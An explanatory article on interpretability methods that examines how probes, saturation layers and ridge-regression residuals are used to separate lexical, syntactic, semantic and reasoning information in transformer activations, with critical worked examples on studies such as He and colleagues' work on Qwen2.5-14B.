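# Separating lexical, syntactic and semantic information in transformer activations

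## Activations, probes and explained variance

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. While it runs, it turns every word into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations or hidden states. A single activation can carry information about which word is at that position, what grammatical structure the word belongs to, and what the sentence means. Some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) tries to split activations into separate parts for words, structure and meaning. Neuroscientists want such parts to find out which aspect of language a brain region responds to, and people who study the models want them as clues to how the network works. Researchers dispute whether the parts really correspond to words, structure and meaning, and whether the model uses them.

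### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each. This vector, called the static embedding, ignores context, so "bear" gets the same one in "The bear slept" and "I cannot bear the noise". A stack of layers then changes the vector step by step. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector after that layer. *Far from the Shallow* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. In that model, a ten-token sentence yields 490 vectors, counting the embeddings as layer 0, or about 2.5 million numbers.

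In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. He and colleagues therefore used the last token's activation to represent the sentence in their probing experiments. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, concatenated or averaged the activations of several tokens instead. In an informal check, they found that last-token activations gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

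A layer does not overwrite its input. It computes something and adds the result:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $h^{(\ell)}$ the activation after layer $\ell$, and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network in layer $k$. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers communicate.

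Later activations therefore contain earlier ones only as terms in a sum, so the earlier ones can't always be recovered. A total of 7, for example, could come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. Recovery is often possible in a transformer because the space is large, and layers can write into different subspaces (sets of directions) without disturbing each other. According to Elhage and colleagues, what a layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components delete information by adding the negative of what they read. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites convincing evidence of such deletion in a small model, where several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) remove what a first-layer head wrote.

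Rotating the whole residual stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the architecture does not tie any single coordinate to a property such as "plural". A syntactic part of the stream, if there is one, is more likely to be a direction or a subspace. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written into the stream. Different kinds of information therefore probably have to share directions, and we should not expect a clean split by default.

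### Words, structure and meaning

Lexical information concerns which words occur. The two "bear" sentences above share a piece of it although they share neither structure nor meaning.

Syntactic information concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. In their study, Acevedo and colleagues use a working definition in which two sentences share syntax if they have the same sequence of parts of speech. Their pair "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" meets this definition, although the sentences have different content words and unrelated meanings.

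Semantic information concerns what a sentence means. The same study pairs "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care", which has roughly the same meaning in a different structure.

These pairs make the division look clearer than it is. Linguists in the generative tradition, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, hold that syntax is autonomous. Their standard example is "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, while the same five words in reverse order are both nonsensical and ungrammatical. Functionalist linguists regard structure and meaning as entangled. Construction grammar goes furthest and denies any boundary between vocabulary and grammar. It treats both as constructions, each of which pairs a form with a meaning. In "Bob cut Joe the bread", a listener understands that the bread passes to Joe, although "cut" alone does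 not mean giving. Construction grammarians attribute that meaning to the sentence pattern. Lexicalist theories hold that the verb determines the roles of its subject and objects.

Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, examined this dispute in language models. One experiment put verbs into sentences of random words that kept only the pattern of a construction, and measured the distance from each verb's activation to those of typical verbs for that pattern, such as a verb of giving. Li concluded that the models contain knowledge of such constructions. If that is right, even a perfect method for removing sentence structure will also remove some meaning.

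Brain researchers have not settled how to divide linguistic information either. Psycholinguists once linked violations of meaning to one electrical response (the N400) and violations of grammar to another (the P600), but Li recounts that they gave up this dichotomy after further evidence. Researchers also disagree on how many parts to look for. He et al. separate lexicon, syntax, meaning and reasoning, while an earlier scheme in the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) has lexical, compositional, syntactic and semantic parts. Researchers chose these categories, and the activations may or may not divide the same way.

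### Probes and minimal pairs

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from activations, while the model itself stays frozen. The usual choice is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a noun is plural, it computes

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a list of weights of the same length, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples held back from training.

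A linear probe divides activations with a flat boundary, such as one with plural nouns on one side and singular nouns on the other. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in an arrangement that no flat boundary captures. A more flexible probe would detect more of this information, but it can also learn the task from its own training examples, in which case high accuracy reveals more about the probe than about the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and the model's training data. He gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison.

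Careful examples help. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, such as grammaticality: "These casseroles disgust Kayla" is fine and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is not. The example comes from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of template-generated English sentences, which Li describes. The simplest test with such a pair looks only at the model's predictions and counts the model as correct if

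$$P(\text{disgust} \mid \text{These casseroles}) > P(\text{disgusts} \mid \text{These casseroles})$$

Models give low probability to rare words, so without the pairing, a good sentence full of rare words could score below a bad sentence made of common ones.

The same pairs also serve for probing. He and colleagues feed in each sentence alone, take the last token's activation at every layer, and train a linear probe to identify the correct sentence. They use the results to decide at what depth each kind of information appears. But the sentences in a minimal pair still differ in a word, so unless the dataset also contains sentences in which "disgusts" is the right form, a probe could score well on word identity alone and be mistaken for a detector of grammar.

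### Ridge regression and explained variance

A probe predicts a label. To find out how much of one set of activations another set already accounts for, researchers predict whole vectors, and the standard tool is ridge regression. Let each row of $X$ be a token's activation at an early layer and each row of $Y$ the same token's activation at a later one. Ridge regression finds the table of coefficients $W$ that minimises

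$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error, summed over all tokens and dimensions. The right-hand term penalizes large coefficients, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Between two layers of Qwen2.5-14B, $W$ has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, about 26 million, and He and colleagues fitted theirs on roughly 160,000 tokens of podcast transcripts. Without the penalty, a regression of that size tends to fit chance patterns in the sample.

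The regression residual, $Y - XW$, is the part of $Y$ that the prediction misses. It is unrelated to the residual stream, which is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. The "residual embeddings" of He and colleagues are regression residuals, computed by subtracting from one layer's activations what an earlier layer's activations predict.

Explained variance measures how good the prediction was:

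$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true vector for token $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all tokens. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression did no better than always predicting the average.

The residuals of a ridge regression can still have a linear relation to the predictor, as a constructed example with single numbers in place of vectors shows. Let $x$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and let $y$ take the values −3, −3, 1 and 5. With no penalty, the best slope is 2, the residuals are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the explained variance is 1 − 4/44, or 91%. These residuals have no correlation with $x$. With $\alpha = 10$, the slope shrinks to 1, the explained variance drops to 68%, and the residuals become −1, −2, 0 and 3, which are positively correlated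 with $x$. A real fit with plenty of data and a modest $\alpha$ will leave a much weaker relation than this.

Explained variance also gives more weight to dimensions that vary more, whether or not they carry more information. The transformer primer reports that the residual stream has outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest. Suppose, in another constructed example, that one dimension has a variance of 100 across tokens, while 99 others have a variance of 0.1 each. A regression that predicts the first dimension perfectly but explains none of the variance in the other 99 still explains 91% of the total. The information that distinguishes a question from a statement could be entirely in the remaining 9%.

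Researchers can also split activations without choosing properties or layers in advance, using a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name. These directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons, but the decomposition is not unique, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

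### Readable, isolated, used

Papers in this area make claims of three different strengths, often in similar words:

- **Readable**: someone can read the property from an activation. A probe that beats sensible baselines is enough to show this.
- **Isolated**: a component of the activation contains that property and little else. Here probes for the property must succeed on the component, and probes for other properties must largely fail.
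- **Used**: the model relies on the component to compute its output. To test this, a researcher changes the component while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Information can be readable without being isolated or used, as a handwritten shopping list shows. An expert might tell from the slant and smudges that the writer is left-handed, so handedness is readable from the list. It is not isolated, because the strokes that reveal it also spell "milk". The shopper does not use it either, and would buy the same groceries from a copy written by a right-handed person. If the writer had put "left-handed" in a corner of the page, the information would be isolated as well as readable, but the shopper would still ignore it.

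Neural networks can also encode information they don't need. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. Such information may plausibly come from earlier processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information that later computation never accesses. This should be common in a residual stream, where information stays until something removes it.

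A model can also rely on activations from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. At the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer. Because the experiments cover a narrow task in image models, they don't show how often probe accuracy and causal effect differ in language models. They do show that probe accuracy can't replace a test of whether the model uses the information.

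Isolation matters for that test too. If a researcher removes a "syntactic" component that also carries word identity, and the model's predictions get worse, the loss of either syntax or word identity could be the cause. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) attributes to Ravfogel and colleagues the requirement that an intervention alter one intended factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and come with a prediction from linguistic theory about which way the behaviour will shift.

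## Probing layer by layer to find where features appear

Subtracting syntax from meaning requires first choosing which layer's activations represent each. The usual method is to train a probe at every layer and see how its accuracy changes with depth. Researchers plotted these accuracy curves for years before anyone used them for subtraction, and the early results looked tidy.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

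Language software used to work as a pipeline. One program tagged each word's part of speech and another parsed the sentence into phrases. Programs further along the pipeline found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched pronouns to the things they refer to (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same steps inside BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in masked words. Each token in BERT can attend to the words on both sides of it. The researchers froze BERT's weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the activations of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT's own processing.

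They measured depth in two ways. In the first, one probe reads a weighted sum of all layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1, and training adjusts them together with the probe. A task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$.

The other measure is cumulative. It uses a series of probes, one with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

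$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The expected layer is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to label an example correctly, excluding examples it already labels correctly at layer 0. In one of the datasets, the probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, so the expected layer for parts of speech describes a small, difficult minority of words.

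In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. The largest gains in score mostly came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since many examples can be guessed from shallow statistics. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) cautions that the mixing weights are determined by the training data alone, so they don't show which layers matter for unseen text.

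The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label Toronto as a place. They switch the label to organisation (the sports team) after the semantic-role probe identifies Toronto as the thing being "smoked", so a later step of the pipeline seems to correct an earlier one.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with ten sentence-level tasks and the 12-layer version of BERT. They probed the activation of a special token that BERT places before each sentence, one layer at a time, and summarised the result as surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their accuracies allow a closer look:

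| Task | Their category | Best accuracy (layer) | Earliest layer less than one point below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 96.2% (3) | 2 |
| Which words occur | surface | 69.8% (4) | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 41.3% (6) | 2 |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 84.1% (7) | 6 |
| Word order | syntactic | 87.0% (9) | 9 |
| Tense | semantic | 90.0% (9) | 5 |
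| Number of the subject | semantic | 88.1% (6) | 6 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 82.2% (7) | 4 |
| Replaced noun or verb | semantic | 65.2% (12) | 11 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 78.7% (9) | 9 |

On average, the best layer rises from 3.5 for surface tasks to 7.3 for syntactic tasks and 8.6 for semantic tasks. But the categories overlap a lot. In the last column, whether the object is singular or plural (a semantic task) is available at layer 4, while word order (a syntactic task) is available only at layer 9. Tense and number count as semantic here, but many linguists would consider them grammatical. Without them, the semantic category has only two tasks, both about detecting whether a sentence has been altered.

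Some evidence for the order doesn't depend on probes. Li modelled the activations at each layer with a Gaussian distribution and measured how improbable the activations of anomalous sentences were. In RoBERTa, grammatical anomalies generally stood out at earlier layers than semantic ones, and violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. However, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for the order in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and, according to Li and Subramani (2025) in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, argued that depth alone does not fully explain the pattern.

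### The saturation layer

Minimal pairs give all the tasks the same format, which makes the layers easier to compare. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers try to tell from brain signals which stimulus a person received. They used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer text generator, and BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs per task. For every task and layer, they trained a logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier) on the last token's activation to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their "feature capture depth" is the first layer at which the score reaches 99% of its maximum over all layers.

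A probe on averaged static word vectors could already solve 26 of the benchmark's tasks, so these were set aside. On the other 41, GPT-2 XL needed about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for morphology (mostly agreement between words) and 20 for tasks on the border of syntax and semantics, such as whether "himself" can refer to a given noun. Morphology therefore came after syntax, contrary to what the classical pipeline predicts.

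*Far from the Shallow*, which He and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extends this approach to meaning and reasoning. The researchers try to isolate the part of a model's activations that reflects reasoning and to find out when and where the human brain responds in a similar way. They first look for the layers at which syntax, meaning and reasoning become readable. They then subtract from each of these layers what an earlier one predicts, check whether the results are separate, and use them to predict recordings from electrodes in people's brains. All the later steps depend on which layers they select in the first.

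The search uses final-token probes like those in the 2024 study. For each property, the researchers then pick the saturation layer:

$$L_x = \min\{\, l \;:\; Acc_x(l') - Acc_x(l) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } l' > l \,\}$$

Here $Acc_x(l)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$ on the dataset for property $x$, and $L_x$ is the earliest layer whose accuracy no later layer exceeds by $\varepsilon$ or more. He et al. call $\varepsilon$ a small threshold but give no value for it.

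Accuracy can still fall after the saturation layer, although the formula rules out a later rise. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, sentence length saturates at layer 2 with a tolerance of one point, but accuracy falls from 95.9% there to 69.5% at layer 12. Saturation in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that the information stays readable in deeper layers.

Each property has its own dataset:

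| Property | Dataset | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | BLiMP | The cats annoy Tim. | The cats annoys Tim. |
| Meaning | COMPS-BASE | An oven can heat food. | A refrigerator can heat food. |
| Reasoning | COMPS-WUGS-DIST | After one sentence that calls a wug an oven and another that calls a dax a refrigerator: "Therefore, a wug can heat food." | After the same two sentences: "Therefore, a dax can heat food." |

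The nonsense words in the last dataset should prevent the model from relying on the familiar association between ovens and heat. The model has to infer what a wug is from the first two sentences, one of which is a distraction. He and his colleagues also dropped the BLiMP tasks on which a bag-of-words probe, which ignores word order, scored above 60%. The syntax curve is an average over the remaining 29 tasks.

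In Qwen2.5-14B, syntax saturates at layer 6, meaning at layer 20 and reasoning at layer 30, out of 48. Other models of the Qwen family, sorted here by size, gave the following layers:

| Model | Syntax | Meaning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 16 | 20 |
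| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 17 | 27 |

The only exception to the order is Qwen-1.8B, where syntax and meaning saturate at the same layer. In Qwen1.5-1.8B they are one layer apart, so a different tolerance might produce another tie. The paper's text mentions 17 models, but its full table lists 14.

He and colleagues repeated the search for reasoning with two other datasets, ProntoQA and WinoGrande. From ProntoQA, they took chains of five deductions through invented categories ("Felines are dogs", "Cows are felines"). WinoGrande tests common sense. For example, if John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, the small place should be the garage. On average, the saturation layer differed from that of COMPS-WUGS-DIST by 0.94 layers for ProntoQA and 0.53 for WinoGrande. These averages equal 16/17 and 9/17, so they probably cover 17 models. The 14 models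 in the table give 1.07 and 0.50, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

The results for the small models are more worrying. Qwen3-1.7B has an accuracy of 0.500 on COMPS-WUGS-DIST, exactly chance, and Qwen1.5-1.8B has 0.513. Yet the rule gives them reasoning layers of 19 and 14. If those accuracies come from the same probes, the rule has found only the layer where random gains in accuracy stop, because it returns a layer even for a property that no probe can read. Qwen2.5-14B does better, with an accuracy of 0.691, but that is still far from reliable.

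### One curve, several layers

The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of model. Take two constructed accuracy curves for a 10-layer model, in per cent:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 50 | 64 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| Property B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

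Probes for A improve quickly at first and then slowly. Probes for B stay at chance for two layers and then improve sharply. We assume that cumulative probes would get the same scores as single-layer probes, so that we can apply all the rules to the same numbers.

The peak rule takes the first layer with the highest accuracy, which is layer 10 for A and layer 6 for B. The saturation rule with a tolerance of three points gives layer 7 for A, because 88 is the first value less than three points below 90, and layer 5 for B. For the expected layer, we multiply each gain by its layer number, add the products and divide by the total gain of 40, which gives 110/40, or about 2.8, for A and 167/40, or about 4.2, for B.

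So A lies at layer 2.8, 7 or 10, depending on the rule. If A were syntax and B meaning, the expected layer would put syntax first, and the other two rules would put meaning first. Raising the tolerance from three points to five also changes the result, because A then saturates at layer 5, the same layer as B.

Real curves won't always be this awkward. In Qwen2.5-14B, syntax and meaning are 14 layers apart, so a modest change in the tolerance seems unlikely to reverse their order, though it is hard to be sure without the value of $\varepsilon$. The order deserves more trust than the exact layer numbers, which the subtraction uses.

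### Grammar that is readable from the start

Probing for a different grammatical property gives very different results. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They used both a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the dictionary form of a word in a sentence ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

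In English, linear probes for inflection scored about 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, so there is no layer at which inflection appears. The saturation rule would return one of the first layers, or a layer determined by noise. Linear probes for a word's dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and got worse with depth. The drop was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels, one for each word form, to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. For inflection, probes scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For dictionary words the difference was close to zero, perhaps because a probe that recognises individual word forms can learn a random label for each about as easily as a real one. Li and Subramani warn that the two tasks are not equally hard, because there are far more dictionary words than inflections and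 many of those words are rare. This difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap between the curves.

These results are compatible with a syntax layer of 6 in Qwen2.5-14B, because the plural ending of "cats" is visible in the word itself, while detecting the error in "The cats annoys Tim" requires comparing two words. But "syntax emerges at layer 6" can then mean only that, from layer 6 onwards, a linear probe on the final token has close to its best accuracy at detecting whether a sentence breaks the rules in 29 BLiMP tasks. Other grammatical information is present much earlier.

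The same study gives a reason for caution about methods based on explained variance. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, where some activations are extremely large, a few directions account for 90 or even 95% of the variance, yet probes can still recover inflection from those layers.

Li and Subramani also cite two other 2025 studies of current models. Cheng and colleagues describe a phase of abstraction in the early to middle layers, and Skean and colleagues found that information in intermediate layers often transfers better to other tasks than information in the final layers. Both findings fit a general shift from surface to abstract information, which is a weaker claim than saying that syntax, meaning and reasoning appear in a fixed order.

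### Readable at one layer, computed at another

Even a perfectly measured saturation layer may not be the layer that computes the property. One reason is that a probe reads activations at a particular position. In "The cats annoys Tim", a left-to-right model has enough information to detect the error at "annoys". Suppose it does so at layer 2, and attention copies the result to the final token at layer 5. A probe on the final token would first succeed at layer 5, and we would place the computation three layers too late. In both COMPS pairs in the table above, the two sentences end in the same word, so the final token's vector can't distinguish them at layer 0, and the curve partly measures how many layers it takes for information to reach that token.

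Linear probes can also detect a feature later than the layer where the information needed to compute it first appears. For example, an activation might hold the subject's grammatical number in one coordinate and the verb's in another, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Sentences with correct agreement are then at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and those with incorrect agreement are at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe for agreement fails even though the activation contains both numbers. If a later layer writes the product of these coordinates into a third coordinate, a linear probe succeeds there. The later layer did compute the comparison, but a small neural network used as a probe could have computed it from the earlier activation and succeeded sooner.

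Information can also stay in the residual stream long after the model computes it. Li and Subramani compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention heads. In the middle layers, probes for a word's dictionary form scored roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the stream and only 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs. The stream seems to carry much of this information forward from earlier layers. The saturation rule handles this better than the peak rule because it picks the earliest layer where the probe does well, but it still can't distinguish a layer that computes a property from one that moves or rearranges it.

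### How difficulty can produce an order

If a model resolved short-distance relations in its early layers and long-distance relations in later ones, whether they were syntactic or semantic, then relations from a dataset with longer distances would appear in deeper layers. Researchers who happened to use long sentences to test semantics and short ones to test syntax would therefore find syntax in earlier layers than semantics.

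Jawahar and colleagues' data on subject-verb agreement show how large such effects can be. They used a probe to predict the number of a masked verb and grouped the sentences by how many nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". With none, accuracy was already 90.9% at layer 1 and came within a point of its best value at layer 5. With one, accuracy was 40.4% at layer 1 and peaked at layer 8, and with four it peaked at layer 9. With a one-point tolerance, the saturation layer for the same property therefore moves from 5 to 9 in a 12-layer model.

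Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested how context length affects the expected layer for seven of the tasks in Tenney and colleagues' original BERT study. They defined context length as the distance between the first and last word that a label concerns. Their experiments reproduced the task order that Tenney and colleagues had found, but for several tasks the expected layer rose as they included longer contexts.

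At every range of context lengths, grammatical links between words had a lower expected layer than the recognition of names. But when the examples of grammatical links all had long contexts (nine tokens or more) and the names all had short ones (three to five), the links appeared to come later. Comparing averages can mislead in this way whenever the groups have a different mix of easy and hard cases.

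To remove the effect, we can impose the same mix on both tasks. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, Slobodkin and colleagues compute

$$\sum_{c} \big[\bar{E}(c, t_2) - \bar{E}(c, t_1)\big]\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $\bar{E}(c,t)$ is the expected layer for task $t$ at context length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of examples of $t_1$ with that length. For one pair of tasks, the difference in expected layer became more than 50 times as large after this correction. For another it shrank by 86%, and some pairs changed places.

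Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of context lengths for each task. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so some differences between tasks remain whatever the mix. But with 196 rankings possible, a single observed ranking isn't strong evidence of a pipeline. Context length is also only one of the ways in which datasets differ. In the 2024 minimal-pair study by He and colleagues, tasks whose sentences had deeper syntax trees for their length needed more layers, with a correlation of 0.58.

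The examples in the three datasets behind layers 6, 20 and 30 also differ in length. "An oven can heat food" is a single short clause. Its counterpart in COMPS-WUGS-DIST has three sentences, and the model must connect "wug" in the last with "oven" in the first. ProntoQA and WinoGrande also require the model to combine words that are far apart. We would therefore expect the close agreement between the three reasoning datasets whether layer 30 is the depth for reasoning or for long contexts.

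Length is a less convincing explanation for the gap between layers 6 and 20, because the example pairs for syntax and meaning are about equally short. But COMPS-BASE, unlike most of BLiMP, requires knowledge of what ovens and refrigerators do. Layer 20 might therefore be where facts about familiar objects, rather than meaning in general, become readable at the final token.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of reasoning from that of text length. One could put two irrelevant sentences before each COMPS-BASE pair and a reminder of the relevant object at the start, so that "An oven can heat food" ends a text as long as the wug examples. If the saturation layer stayed near 20, the case for a separate reasoning layer would be much stronger. If it moved towards 30, much of what the method later labels as reasoning could come from keeping track of a longer text.

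## Subtracting what an earlier layer explains

He and colleagues chose layers 6, 20 and 30 of Qwen2.5-14B for syntax, meaning and reasoning, but each of these layers also contains much of the information from earlier layers. Layer 20, for example, contains words and sentence structure along with meaning. The researchers therefore predict each chosen layer from the previous chosen layer and keep only what the prediction misses.

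### Three regressions

The model first processes transcripts of 16 podcast episodes with a context of 50 tokens, and the researchers take every token's activations at layers 0, 6, 20 and 30. The layer-0 activation serves as the lexical part, with nothing subtracted. Three ridge regressions then produce the other parts:

$$E_s = H_6 - g_1(H_0), \qquad E_m = H_{20} - g_2(H_6), \qquad E_r = H_{30} - g_3(H_{20})$$

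$H_6$ contains the layer-6 activations of all tokens, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the fitted predictions. He et al. call $E_s$, $E_m$ and $E_r$ the syntactic, meaning and reasoning embeddings. Each still has 5,120 numbers per token. Each prediction uses the complete activation of the earlier layer, not its residual.

The researchers wanted these embeddings only for the 30-minute episode that patients in their brain study heard, but considered it too short for a stable regression. A rough calculation supports this. When an unpenalised regression with $p$ predictors is fitted on $n$ independent samples and then used on new text, errors in its coefficients add noise with about $p/(n-p)$ times the variance of the residual. The average episode has about 10,000 tokens, so with 5,120 predictors the noise variance would be slightly larger than the residual variance. With all 160,000 tokens, it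 falls to about 3% of the residual variance. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so 3% is probably too optimistic, while the ridge penalty would make the noise from a single episode smaller than this calculation suggests.

The labels come from the minimal pairs used to select the layers. The regressions receive no information about which sentences are grammatical or which conclusions follow. The component labeled "reasoning" is the part of layer 30's activations on podcast transcripts that a linear map from layer 20 fails to predict, and we need further evidence to know whether it has much to do with reasoning.

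### Why a residual is uncorrelated with its predictors

Let $X$ contain the earlier layer's activations and $Y$ the later layer's, one row per token, with the average subtracted from every column. Ordinary least squares picks the $W$ that minimises $\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every entry of $W$ is zero, which gives

$$X^\top (Y - XW) = 0$$

Each entry on the left is the sum, over all tokens, of one coordinate of the predictor times one coordinate of the residual. Because the columns are centred, that sum is $n$ times the covariance. Every coordinate of the residual is therefore uncorrelated with every coordinate of the predictor. If any pair were correlated, we could reduce the error further by adjusting the corresponding coefficient in $W$, but $W$ already minimises the error.

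Ridge regression adds the penalty $\alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$, and the condition becomes

$$X^\top (Y - XW) = \alpha W$$

So the remaining covariance is exactly $\alpha W / n$. In the earlier four-point example, where $\alpha$ was 10 and the slope was 1, the products of $x$ and the residual do add up to 10.

A residual is guaranteed to be uncorrelated with its predictors only across the whole sample used for fitting, so a residual fitted over 16 episodes can still correlate with its predictors in the one episode that the patients heard. It can also still depend on them nonlinearly.

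### Information that belongs to both parts

A constructed example with one number per token shows what happens to shared information. Let $l$ be a lexical feature and $s$ a structural one, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the later layer contain

$$h = 0.8\,l + 0.6\,s$$

If $l$ and $s$ are uncorrelated, regressing $h$ on $l$ gives a slope of 0.8 and leaves a residual of $0.6s$, so the method works perfectly.

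If $l$ and $s$ instead have a correlation of 0.5, the slope, which is the covariance of $h$ and $l$, is 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. This is larger than the true coefficient of $l$ because $l$ also predicts part of $s$. The residual is $0.6s - 0.3l$, with a variance of 0.27 instead of 0.36, so subtracting the lexical part also removes a quarter of the structural variance.

Words and structure correlate in real text. "The" almost always begins a noun phrase, "because" usually begins a clause, and "sleep" rarely takes an object. The static embedding can predict such facts, so the first regression removes them from the syntactic part. The syntactic part would still keep the information that "bear" is a verb in "I cannot bear the noise", to the extent that this is not the word's usual role. The syntactic embedding is therefore closer to structure that the current word doesn't predict than to structure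 as a whole.

The order of subtraction also affects the size of each part. In the correlated example, $h$ has a total variance of 1.48. Subtracting the lexical feature first removes 82% of this variance and leaves 18% for structure. Subtracting the structural feature first from the same activations removes 68% and leaves 32% for words. He and colleagues order their parts by depth, which is a natural choice for a network that computes layer by layer, but it means that whatever words and structure share always counts as lexical.

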